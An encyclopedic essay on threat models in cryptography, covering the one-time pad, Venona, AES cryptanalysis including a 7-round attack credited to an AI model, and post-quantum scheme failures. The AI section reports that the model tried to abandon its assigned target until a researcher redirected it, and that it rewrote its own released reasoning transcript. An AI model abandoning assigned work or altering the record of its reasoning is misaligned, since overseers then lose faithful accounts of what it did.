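# Security systems whose stated threat models held against skilled attackers

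## What it means for a threat model to hold

In computer security, a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, can see and can do. Designers build the system to resist only that attacker. For example, a bank designing card terminals might assume that a thief wants customers' PINs and can handle the terminal and watch its network traffic, but cannot bribe the bank's engineers.

Many people who work in security distrust threat modeling. They reason that attackers are creative and break-ins tend to come through something the defenders never wrote down, so no list of threats will hold against clever attackers. The same worry comes up in artificial intelligence, where developers try to list in advance the ways someone might misuse a model.

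The opinion that any system can be broken is much older than computers. In *A Few Words on Secret Writing* (1841), Edgar Allan Poe declared that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve." A month later, in an addendum called *Secret Writing*, he hedged by saying that he was not offering himself as the test of human ingenuity in general. He also asked readers to send him only ciphers in which a key phrase supplies the substitute letters, so his contest tested only one kind of cipher, although his claim covered them all. The claim is also hard to test because every broken system supports it, and its defenders can always say of an unbroken one that nobody has broken it yet.

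### Listing attacks and limiting access

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access and resources. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives an early, clear example. His enemy wants to learn the content of an enciphered message and has unlimited time and manpower. The enemy can intercept the ciphertext (the scrambled text), knows exactly how the cipher works, and knows how likely each key and each message was before the interception. The enemy lacks only the key, which Shannon assumes reaches the receiver safely, for example by messenger.

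This threat model specifies what the enemy can access instead of listing attacks. A list might include counting letter frequencies, guessing a probable word and trying every key. It could be useful, but it would always lack methods invented later, because methods of attack have no natural boundary. Access does have a boundary. If the enemy sees only the ciphertext, then every attack, including those nobody has thought of, is a procedure that takes the ciphertext and returns a guess. A mathematician can reason about all such procedures together, just as a proof can cover all even numbers without checking each one. A threat model can therefore be complete only if it limits access and is followed by an argument covering everything that access allows.

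An enumerated threat model is one that somebody writes down before the attacks come, in enough detail to determine whether a given attack falls inside it. Having one does not make a system safe, because somebody still has to show that no attack inside the model works. Occasionally a proof does this. For AES, the evidence is mostly that cryptographers have attacked the cipher in public since 1998 without success.

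Designers can also assume an attacker with more access than Shannon's. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, gets them encrypted under the secret key and studies the results. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or other physical effects instead of the intended output. A threat model that gives the attacker only ciphertexts excludes side channels, so an attacker who recovers the key from a machine's power consumption does not contradict the mathematics.

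### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, is a case small enough to check by hand. Write the message as bits. The sender and receiver share a key, which is an equally long string of random bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1. To encrypt, the sender combines message and key position by position with the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ:

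message 1011 ⊕ key 0110 = ciphertext 1101

The receiver applies the same key again and gets 1011 back. An eavesdropper who tries all sixteen possible keys on 1101 gets each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages once and cannot tell which is the right one.

Trying every key works well against weaker ciphers. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon worked through an example whose message began "creas" (he had opened a book in the middle of the word "increases"). The first intercepted letter didn't help the codebreaker, because with 26 equally likely shifts it could stand for any letter. After three letters, four decipherments were still fairly probable. After four, two remained, and the wrong one, "pern", looked likelier than "crea", at 63% to 37%. After the fifth, only the correct decipherment was left.

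The proof that a one-time pad tells the codebreaker nothing takes a few lines. Let M be the message, K the key and C = M ⊕ K the ciphertext, all n bits long. The key is uniformly random and has no connection with the message. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c. Therefore

P(C=c | M=m) = P(K = m ⊕ c) = 1/2ⁿ

This is the same number for every message, so the overall probability of seeing c, averaged over all messages, is also 1/2ⁿ. Bayes' theorem then gives

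P(M=m | C=c) = P(C=c | M=m) × P(M=m) / P(C=c) = P(M=m)

The two factors of 1/2ⁿ cancel. An eavesdropper who was 70% sure the message would be 1011 is still 70% sure after intercepting 1101. Shannon called this property perfect secrecy.

The derivation does not depend on the eavesdropper's intelligence or computing power, because the eavesdropper can work only from c, which is statistically independent of the message. Leo Reyzin quotes Poe's line as the popular view in his Boston University lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*. He contrasts designing a cipher and waiting for somebody to break it with defining what security means and then proving that a construction has it. The second approach succeeds for this cipher, so Poe's line is false if read as a claim about all possible ciphers.

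The one-time pad hides what a message says, but not the fact that someone sent it. Shannon conceded this in a footnote and suggested sending enciphered blanks when there was nothing to report. The pad also does not prevent tampering. If an attacker who can alter the ciphertext in transit flips its third bit, the third bit of the message flips too. This attacker has a different goal and more access, and the proof does not cover either.

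Under perfect secrecy, any ciphertext must be able to stand for any message, and for a given ciphertext each message needs a different key. So there must be at least as many keys as messages, a result that Reyzin calls the Shannon bound. In practice, the two parties need as much key as the total text they will ever send. Shannon thought perfect secrecy suited correspondence at the highest levels of command, or cases with very few possible messages, such as "yes" or "no".

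The same bound explains why nobody may use a pad twice. Suppose the sender encrypts a second message, 0010, with the old key 0110, which gives 0100. The eavesdropper combines the two ciphertexts:

1101 ⊕ 0100 = 1001 = 1011 ⊕ 0010

When two four-bit messages are encrypted with the same key, an eavesdropper can take the exclusive-or of the ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the exclusive-or of the messages. This narrows the possible pairs of messages from 256 to sixteen. There are only sixteen possible keys, too few to conceal which of the 256 pairs was sent. If the eavesdropper can guess one message, they can compute the other. An attacker with chosen-plaintext access can recover the key itself by combining one known message with its ciphertext.

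### Venona

Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads in the 1940s, but American codebreakers in a US Army programme later codenamed Venona still read some of their telegrams. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a documentary history published by the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, put the total at more than 2,900 telegrams read at least in part.

A Soviet code clerk first used a codebook, which mapped words to numbers, to turn the text into four-digit groups. The clerk then added random digits from a page of the pad, digit by digit. All the security came from this second step, so under its own threat model Moscow had little reason to hurry to replace a captured codebook. Finnish troops took one from a consulate in June 1941, and Moscow knew by the end of that year that the Germans had it, but did not replace it until late 1943.

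The problem arose when the pads were printed. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, explains in Benson and Warner's volume that for a few months in early 1942 the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into separate books. He says the reason is unknown, but Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA overview, attributes the duplication to the German advance on Moscow. The clerks had not been careless, since each could use every page once, as instructed, while a clerk in another mission used its duplicate.

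In autumn 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs in trade telegrams that pad pages had been duplicated. A year later the team realised that the messages carried a group of pad digits in the clear. If the same group appeared in the same position in two messages, both had probably used the same page. Hatch (2022) points out in *Venona* that using a page twice did not guarantee that anyone could recover the text, and the analysts had to invent new methods. Even after stripping away the pad digits, they still needed the codebook, which the linguist Meredith Gardner rebuilt by analysis alone. He read his first messages in 1946. One that he read that December listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project.

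NSA's *Venona Story* divides the passages that codebreakers failed to read into "unrecovered" ones, which more material might have opened, and "unrecoverable" ones, where the Soviets had used the pad properly and no cryptanalyst could ever succeed. Of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow, 1.8% were readable for 1942, 15% for 1943 and 49% for 1944. NSA attributes the rise to the growing number of duplicate pages in use. The comparison between years is imperfect because the KGB also changed its codebook around 1944, and the older one was harder to reconstruct. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the proof, since skilled people worked on this traffic for 37 years and broke only messages for which the printing centre had duplicated pad pages.

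### Broken, bypassed or held

A system is broken inside its stated threat model if an attacker defeats its guarantee using only what the model allows. If the attacker succeeds by using something the model assumed away, they have bypassed the system outside the model. The guarantee has held, at least so far, if capable attackers have tried to defeat it and it still stands.

Venona was a bypass. The proof that the one-time pad is secure requires a fresh random key for each message, but the Soviet printing centre supplied reused keys, so the proof remains valid even though the messages were read. A bypass can be as bad as a break for the people relying on a system. In 1949, investigators used the telegrams to identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet source on the atomic bomb.

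This difference matters a great deal for the claim under test. A break inside the model means that the defenders missed something they said they had covered, as Poe's view predicts. A bypass means that they reasoned soundly from a false assumption, which someone can check. Defenders cannot work out what to fix from a theory that treats the two alike.

Most modern systems have more assumptions to check than a pad does. The pad's guarantee fits into one equation, but software must be checked against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Engineers have formally verified seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Such a proof always relies on a trusted computing base, the hardware, software and tools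 that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The Soviet system relied on the KGB's printing centre in the same way, and nobody who held a single pad book could have seen that the centre had failed.

### What would count as a counterexample

If defenders can redraw the threat model after an attack, they can reclassify any break as a bypass, meaning an attack outside the model. A counterexample to the claim therefore needs a guarantee stated in advance. The system's design must also be open to inspection, and skilled attackers must have made a sustained effort to defeat it. How much effort is enough is a matter of judgement, but a weekend contest is too little, and decades of attempts by people whose careers would benefit from a break are about the best evidence of this kind available.

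The demand for an open design goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. In 1883 he laid down six principles for military ciphers, the second of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Every secret is a place where the system can fail, so there should be few of them and they should be easy to replace. Keys are better suited to this than designs because users can change a key in a minute.

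Shannon made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system", and called it pessimistic and hence safe. He added that it clearly defines what the opponent knows, which an enumerated threat model needs to do. Another reason, from Reyzin, is that published designs receive more scrutiny, so their faults are more likely to surface early.

A lack of reported breaks is much weaker evidence when the system is secret, because it could also mean that nobody has seriously tried to break it, or that those who succeeded kept quiet. Both happened with the Soviet telegrams in the Venona project. The Army had been collecting them since 1939, but according to Cryptologic Almanac nobody made a serious attempt on them before February 1943, because everyone believed the system was unbreakable. After 1946, the people who had succeeded kept quiet. In 1948 newspapers reported a remark by Elizabeth Bentley,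 a former Soviet courier, that the Americans had been close to breaking a Russian code during the war, and for almost thirty years the public heard virtually nothing more. The first translations came out in July 1995.

The two periods looked the same from outside. According to Phillips, even Moscow probably learned of the flaw from its agents William Weisband and Kim Philby, and by the time it saw the consequences, its clerks had used most of the duplicate pages.

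## AES: a cipher attacked in public since 1998

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the cipher used for most encrypted web traffic. It uses a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits to turn each 128-bit block of data into another 128-bit block. Because one key can encrypt much more text than its own length, the Shannon bound rules out perfect secrecy. The security of AES depends instead on how much computation an attack takes, and nobody knows how to prove that no fast attack exists.

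### An open competition

In January 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it would choose a new public cipher. It wanted one that was royalty-free worldwide and could protect sensitive government data "well into the twenty-first century" (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). By August 1998 NIST had accepted fifteen candidates from twelve countries, and it asked cryptographers everywhere to attack them. Nearly 200 cryptographers met in Rome in March 1999 (Dworkin, 1999). NIST then cut the field to five and received another 37 papers and 136 sets of public comments.

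The entrants had good reason to examine one another's work closely. Eli Biham, one of the designers of the finalist Serpent, had co-invented differential cryptanalysis, among the most powerful general methods for attacking ciphers. Most of the designers of Twofish, another finalist, also worked on one of the best early attacks on Rijndael, the entry by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

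NIST selected Rijndael in October 2000. It had considered naming a backup in case someone broke the winner, but settled on one cipher, partly because products would continue to support older approved ciphers. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* made the choice official in November 2001.

### One round, step by step

AES arranges the sixteen bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid. It then repeats a scrambling step called a round, ten times for a 128-bit key and twelve or fourteen times for the longer ones. Each round has four parts:

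1. SubBytes replaces every byte with another, using a fixed table called the S-box.
2. ShiftRows rotates the second row by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three, so the four bytes of a column end up in four different columns.
3. MixColumns replaces each column with four new bytes, each of which depends on all four old ones.
4. AddRoundKey combines the grid with sixteen bytes of key material by exclusive-or. A procedure called the key schedule derives fresh material for each round from the user's key.

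The last round leaves out MixColumns. The cipher also has an extra key addition before the first round, because anyone can undo a step that comes before the first use of the key, so such a step adds no security. The designers give this reason in their 1999 proposal, which NIST now distributes with Daemen and Rijmen's *Note on naming* (2003).

If two messages differ in a single byte, MixColumns spreads the difference over a column, so they differ in four bytes after one round. In the second round, ShiftRows moves those four bytes into four different columns and MixColumns spreads each difference over its column, so all sixteen bytes differ.

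The S-box is the only nonlinear part of AES. Without it, every bit of ciphertext would be an exclusive-or of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could solve for the key with ordinary algebra.

### The security claim as a game

Cryptographers usually state the security of a block cipher as a game. A referee gives the attacker a sealed box. It contains either AES with a random key k, written E_k, or a random permutation, which is a one-to-one rearrangement of all 128-bit blocks picked at random from every possible one. The attacker, A, may feed in any blocks and study what comes out, and finally answers 1 for "AES" or 0 for "random". The attacker's advantage is

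|Pr[A(E_k) = 1] − Pr[A(random permutation) = 1]|

Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and someone who is always right has an advantage of 1. The game specifies the attacker's access instead of listing attack methods, as a complete threat model must. It also covers attacks that don't recover the key. If an attacker could use AES ciphertexts to learn anything about the messages that a random permutation would hide, they could use the same method to distinguish AES from a random permutation. The game excludes physical leaks, such as the timing of the code that runs AES, and gives the attacker only one key to attack.

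An attacker with unlimited computing power can always find an AES key by getting a few blocks encrypted and trying keys until one reproduces the results. After t attempts, the attacker's advantage is about t/2^128 for a 128-bit key. At a trillion keys a second, a full search would take about ten billion billion years. The practical claim for AES is that nobody can get a noticeable advantage with a feasible amount of work. A stricter claim is that no attack takes less work than trying every key.

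Daemen and Rijmen's proposal set an even higher goal, which they called K-security. It required that no attack do better against Rijndael than against most possible ciphers of the same size, even if the attacker could choose relations between several secret keys.

*Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in groups of four encryptions that is eight times as likely in AES reduced to seven rounds (probability 2^-250.4) as in a random permutation (2^-253.4). To detect the difference, an attacker needs 2^126.2 encryptions, more than a quarter of all possible blocks, and then succeeds about 77.8% of the time. If that is the chance of a correct answer when the reduced cipher and the random permutation are equally likely, the advantage is 0.56.

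### The four-round argument

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference (the exclusive-or of the two) and looks for an output difference that appears more often than it would by chance. Within an AES round, only the S-box makes the output difference uncertain. The round key cancels, because (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y, and ShiftRows and MixColumns turn one known difference into another.

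Nasr and Carlini note in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (2026) that, for any nonzero input difference to the AES S-box and any chosen output difference, either zero, two or four of the 256 possible byte values produce that output difference. The probability of getting it is therefore at most 4/256, or 2^-6.

An S-box is "active" if the two messages differ in the byte that enters it. The designers chose MixColumns to force as many active S-boxes as possible. If the messages differ anywhere in a column, they differ in at least five of the eight bytes that make up the column before and after MixColumns. For example, one differing byte becomes four, and two become at least three.

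Now follow any difference through four rounds. Pick a column that is active in the second round's MixColumns. It has at least five nonzero bytes before and after that step. ShiftRows took the bytes before it from different columns of the first round, and will send the bytes after it to different columns in the third. So the first and third rounds have at least five active columns between them. Each of those columns also has at least five nonzero bytes before and after MixColumns, and each of those bytes belongs to a different active S-box. That makes at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes, and the probability of the whole path is at most

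(2^-6)^25 = 2^-150

For any input difference, only 2^127 pairs of blocks exist. On average 2^127 × 2^-150 = 2^-23 of them follow a given path, which is about one pair for every eight million keys, so for almost every key, an attacker has no such pair to use.

The theorem bounds the probability of a single path, but many paths can lead from the same input difference to the same output difference. *Understanding Two-Round Differentials in AES*, by Daemen and Rijmen, studies how the probabilities of such paths add up, and Dinur (2025), in *New Techniques for Analyzing Differentials with Application to AES*, was still developing tools for this nearly thirty years after AES was designed. Multiplying the S-box probabilities along a path also treats the S-boxes as independent, which is reasonable on average over round keys but may not hold for a particular key. The argument covers only attackers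 who follow exact differences under one key.

The designers already knew of a different kind of attack, the Square attack, which uses 256 messages that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, the exclusive-or of all 256 results is zero in every byte, whatever the key. An attacker who guesses some key bytes in the outer rounds can use this to break six rounds faster than by trying every key.

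Daemen and Rijmen listed "Resistance against all known attacks" as their first design criterion, and included extra rounds to guard against unknown ones. For a 128-bit key, the best shortcut attack they knew worked on up to six rounds, so they added four more. Two rounds spread a change over the whole block, so the extra four are equivalent to spreading it fully once more at each end of the cipher.

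### Twenty-six years of published attacks

A reduced-round attack targets a weakened version of a cipher that repeats its scrambling step fewer times than the real one. Cryptographers publish such attacks to measure the security margin, the gap between the strongest known attack and the full cipher. The table lists the main results against AES-128 with a single unknown key. Time is measured in encryptions, and trying every key takes 2^128.

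| Year | Attack | Rounds (of 10) | Chosen plaintexts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Ferguson and colleagues | 7 | 2^128 − 2^119 | 2^120 |
| 2010 | Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir | 7 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2011 | Bogdanov and colleagues | 10 | 2^88 | 2^126.1 |
| 2013 | Derbez, Fouque and Jean | 7 | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | Nasr and Carlini | 7 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

The attack in the first row comes from *Improved Cryptanalysis of Rijndael* (2000), by Niels Ferguson and colleagues, most of them from the Twofish team. It needs the encryptions of 511 of every 512 possible blocks. Anyone with that collection could already read almost any message by looking it up, so the attack is useful only for measuring the cipher's strength.

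The 2011 attack is the only one in the table that reaches all ten rounds. In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) sorted the keys into groups whose calculations overlap and did the shared parts only once. Their method still tries every key, but with less computation. It cuts the work by a factor of about 3.7 for AES-128, and takes the equivalent of 2^189.7 encryptions for AES-192 and 2^254.4 for AES-256. This disproves the strict claim that nothing beats trying every key, but the practical claim still easily holds, because a search that would have taken ten billion billion years now takes about three billion billion.

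### The 2009 attacks with related keys

Attacks on the longer-key versions had done much better two years earlier, but they required a different kind of access. In *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (2009), Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked every round of both versions. Their attack on AES-256 takes about 2^99.5 encryptions, far fewer than the 2^256 needed to try every key.

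The attacker in this model doesn't know any key, but can have messages encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. The four-round argument depends on the round keys cancelling out, which they don't when the keys differ. AddRoundKey then introduces a difference of its own. If the attacker chooses the key differences carefully, this cancels the difference already in the data, so fewer S-boxes are active. The key schedule of AES-256 makes this easier because differences spread through it slowly. AES-128 has a different key schedule, and this attack does not apply to it.

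Ordinary uses of AES almost never let an attacker see data encrypted under related keys. A browser and a website agree on a fresh random key for each connection, and an attacker can't make them repeat the conversation with chosen key bits flipped. Other designs can expose AES to related keys. Some hash functions feed outside data into a cipher's key input, and a careless protocol might make each new key by adding 1 to the old one.

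Daemen and Rijmen's stated goal of K-security covered chosen relations between keys, so this attack showed that the versions with longer keys failed to meet it. The attack falls outside the narrower promise of security for one random key. Cryptographers had used games of this kind since the 1980s, so that promise wasn't invented to excuse the failure, and it is the one that matters to people who encrypt data.

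### The long campaign against seven rounds

The best attacks on seven rounds are meet-in-the-middle attacks, which compute forward from the message and backward from the ciphertext and look for a match. Nasr and Carlini trace this family of attacks to Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk, who began in 2008 with an observation about four rounds of AES.

If 256 messages agree in fifteen bytes and take every possible value in the remaining one, encrypting them with four rounds of AES and recording the first byte of each result gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but Demirci and Selçuk showed that 25 bytes of the cipher's internal state determine the list, so AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. An attacker can calculate them all in advance, without knowing the key, and store them in a table.

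To attack seven rounds, the attacker treats four as the core and strips away one round before it and two after it. This requires guessing nine bytes of key material: four before the core, four in the last round and one in the second-to-last. If the guess is right, the resulting list is in the table. With an eighth round at the end, each byte of the core's output would depend on all sixteen bytes of the last round key, and guessing sixteen bytes is no better than trying every key.

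A table of 2^200 entries is too large to be useful against a 128-bit key. In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir reduced the table to 2^127 entries. They noticed that one key byte affects only the order of the list, so they ignored the order and recorded how often each value occurs. They also used only messages from a pair whose differences have 1, 4, 16, 4 and 1 nonzero bytes at successive points. In 2013, Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean found further constraints on the same bytes and reduced the table to 2^80 entries, or 2^88 in a version that needs less data.

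The first four numbers in that pattern add up to 25, the minimum in the designers' theorem. But these attackers need to know only where the differences fall, not their values. Far more pairs meet that weaker condition, and the bound of 2^-150 does not apply to it. Suitable pairs are still so rare that the attacker must request 2^105 encryptions to have about a 63% chance of getting one.

### The attack found by Claude Mythos Preview

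Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a faster version of the 2013 attack, and Anthropic published it in July 2026. The 2013 attack examines 2^72 candidate pairs. For each pair it tries 2^24 combinations of key guesses, and a factor of 2^8 comes from the one key byte in the second-to-last round. The S-box lies between this byte and the table, so the trick of ignoring the order does not remove that factor.

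The new method, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, uses the way the S-box is built. Bytes can be added, multiplied and divided in a special 256-element number system, in which addition is exclusive-or. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte t, applies a fixed linear scrambling L and adds a constant c:

S(t) = L(1/t) ⊕ c

Let a and a′ be the first bytes of two results in the list, and let κ be the unknown key byte. From the ciphertexts the attacker can calculate v = S(a) ⊕ κ and v′ = S(a′) ⊕ κ. Adding these cancels both κ and c, and undoing L gives 1/a ⊕ 1/a′. The table, on the other hand, contains the difference d = a ⊕ a′. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives

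1/a ⊕ 1/a′ = d / (a² ⊕ ad)

and the reciprocal of that is

g = a²/d ⊕ a

The attacker knows g from the ciphertexts and can get d from the table. The byte a is unknown, but if one message is the reference for the other 255, a is the same in every comparison. So the collection of g values is the collection of 1/d values, with each value multiplied by the same unknown number and shifted by another.

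The attacker needs a fingerprint that stays the same under any such multiplication and shift. For each of the 256 possible byte values, the attacker records whether it occurs an odd or an even number of times. This gives a string of 256 bits, and multiplying and shifting the data only reorders them. Certain sums over the data then fix a standard scale and shift, so the attacker can rearrange the strings from both sides into the same form without knowing a. If the other guesses are right, the two fingerprints match. The attacker doesn't have to guess κ, because a later step recovers it with little computation.

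Dropping the guess cuts the main loop from 2^96 repetitions to 2^88. The obvious way to compute the first fingerprint, which Nasr and Carlini describe, is so slow that it cancels the gain. With a better method, each repetition takes slightly more work than in the old attack, and the total is 2^91.4. Further shortcuts bring it to 2^89.3, although that figure depends more heavily on how operations are counted. When the researchers timed the main pieces of code on a real processor, the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack, or about 115 times faster when they gave the old attack the same programming improvements.

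The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, now by far its largest requirement. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, an independent walkthrough, estimates that transmitting that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini concede that their main attack is not an improvement by the usual measure, the largest of data, time and memory. A second version that balances the three lowers that measure from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

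### How the researchers checked it

Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so the evidence that this one works is indirect. Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a miniature relative of AES with seven rounds and a 24-bit key, and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered 50 out of 50 keys, but they took two shortcuts. They built only the one table entry that should match, and they used the key to find the rare pair of messages. In another test they tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct value produced the right fingerprint.

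They also used Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs, to prove a limit on false matches. The proof assumes that wrong guesses produce random data. It covers the complete fingerprint, but the attack stores only thirteen bytes of it. The estimate of false matches for the attack as described is based on measurements.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the model with the central idea, the optimisations and the arguments for correctness. People chose the target, built the software in which the model worked, and had to stop it from giving up. In early output reproduced in the paper, the model called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and reported that there was nothing easy to find. Later it tried to switch to a different cipher, and a researcher told it not to. The idea came after about three days and the refinements a few days later,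 at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was right.

Anthropic also released *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge*. The model rewrote the transcript for clarity, so the released version is weaker evidence of how the discovery happened than the original would be.

Better support came one day after the announcement, when Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which also uses the reciprocal in the S-box to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack. The paper has four authors and introduces three new techniques, so it is very unlikely to have been written overnight in response. The agreement makes it more likely that the weakness in seven rounds is real.

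The formula for the S-box had been public since 1998, but 28 years passed before anyone published this use of it in the seven-round attack. The designers chose the formula because it resists differential attacks so well, and because a short formula leaves little room for a hidden trapdoor. The episode gives some support to the view that creative attackers always find something the defenders did not list. But the defenders had not relied on their list being complete. They included the three remaining rounds to protect against attacks they hadn't thought of, and the new idea did not extend the attack to any of those rounds.

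The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggested that the most important result might be that the model found no stronger attack and none against the full cipher. That is encouraging, but the prompts Anthropic published directed the model at reduced versions, so they don't document a determined attempt on all ten rounds. The model did considerably more damage to HAWK, a proposed signature scheme with much more mathematical structure.

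### Later results and quantum search

Work on reduced versions continued through the autumn. *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, 2026) reported a practical key recovery on four rounds with the lowest data requirement yet. Other papers assumed an attacker with less access. *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Kara and Balıkçı, 2026) considered an eavesdropper who sees only ciphertexts, and Sun, List and Zhang (2026) asked which attacks still work when the attacker sees random messages instead of choosing them. At the end of November, rumours spread that an AI model had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method of a different kind from AES. According to Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (2026), Anthropic had actually found a theoretical weakness in a specialised scheme meant to resist quantum computers. By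 early December 2026, no published attack on full AES had improved on the 2011 result in any practical way.

Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps, so a large one could break AES-128 with roughly 2^64 quantum evaluations of the cipher instead of 2^128 ordinary ones. These evaluations have to run one after another, and even at an optimistic one microsecond each, one machine would need about 460,000 years. A hundred machines would make the search only ten times faster, and finishing within a year would take around 200 billion machines. Users who want more safety can switch to AES-256, for which the quantum search needs about 2^128 steps.

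### Held, but not proved

Nobody has published a feasible attack on the full AES cipher when it uses a single random key, even if the attacker can choose the messages. Two stricter claims have failed: K-security, for the longer keys, in 2009, and the claim that no method is faster than trying every key, in 2011, when an attack was faster by a factor of less than four.

The four-round theorem rules out one kind of path. For everything else, the evidence is the record of failed attempts to break the cipher. That record is hard to assess because most of it is unpublished. Aumasson counts thousands of hours of scrutiny of established designs like AES, most of it unsuccessful and so never written up. The published attacks are more informative. In 26 years, the best attack that improves on brute force by more than a small factor has advanced by only one round, from seven to eight, though it now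 needs much less computation. The eight-round attack still takes 2^124.9 operations. If specialists were slowly closing in on a serious flaw, we would expect the number of rounds to keep rising.

A secret break is still possible, and the Venona codebreakers kept their work secret for decades. In 2003, however, the US government approved AES for classified information. If the NSA had known of a practical attack, it would have been taking a strange risk, since a rival agency could find the same attack.

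## Ciphers, hash functions and signatures that fell

AES might have survived by luck. If designers propose dozens of ciphers and attackers break most of them, a few will survive whatever their quality, and people will cite those few as proof of good design. To judge AES fairly, we need to know how often comparable designs fail.

### How often new designs fail

The best count comes from NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition, a search for public-key encryption and signature schemes that resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. NIST posted 69 complete submissions in late 2017. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that cryptographers had attacked eight of them by the end of that year.

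Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed all 69 submissions. He counts a submission as broken if a published attack on its smallest proposed version takes less computation than a key search on AES-128, the minimum strength NIST allowed. If the amount of computation is unclear, he counts the submission as unbroken. By this standard, attackers broke 21 submissions in the first round, which ended in January 2019, and another 12 by December 2023, for a total of 33 (48%). Some fell just short of the minimum, and others fell far short. The attack on one scheme, CFPKM, ran faster than the designers' own software for legitimate users.

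Bernstein also cites an estimate that attackers publicly broke about a third of the fifteen AES candidates within a year. Attackers broke 30% of the post-quantum submissions in a first round of about thirteen months, so the two sets of candidates started out about equally fragile. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a break, however.

AES therefore came from a group in which failure was common, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the five AES finalists. Of the 48 post-quantum submissions that survived their first round, a quarter were broken within the next five years. At that rate, we would expect at least one of the five AES finalists to have been broken by now. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the four losing finalists have received less attention than AES, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why all five remain unbroken.

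### DES and its short key

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which AES later replaced, in the 1970s with help from the NSA, and it became a US standard in 1977. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990, they found that DES resisted it unusually well. Their first version of the attack was faster than exhaustive key search only against DES reduced to fifteen or fewer of its sixteen rounds. A later version worked against all sixteen but needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known of the technique by 1974, had built the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

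The designers of DES had apparently not prepared for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The attacker looks for exclusive-ors of message, ciphertext and key bits that equal 0 slightly more or less than half the time. Matsui's attack on full DES needed about 2^43 known messages, so it was a real break within the threat model but awkward to use.

DES fell because its 56-bit key was too short. A key of that length has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a search machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

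### MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2

A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short string called a digest. It is collision-resistant if nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest. Someone who signs a document usually signs its digest, so an attacker who finds a collision can get a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

Trying random inputs produces a collision in an n-bit digest after about 2^(n/2) attempts, because that many inputs form about 2^(n−1) pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^−n. An attack counts as a break if it finds a collision with less work.

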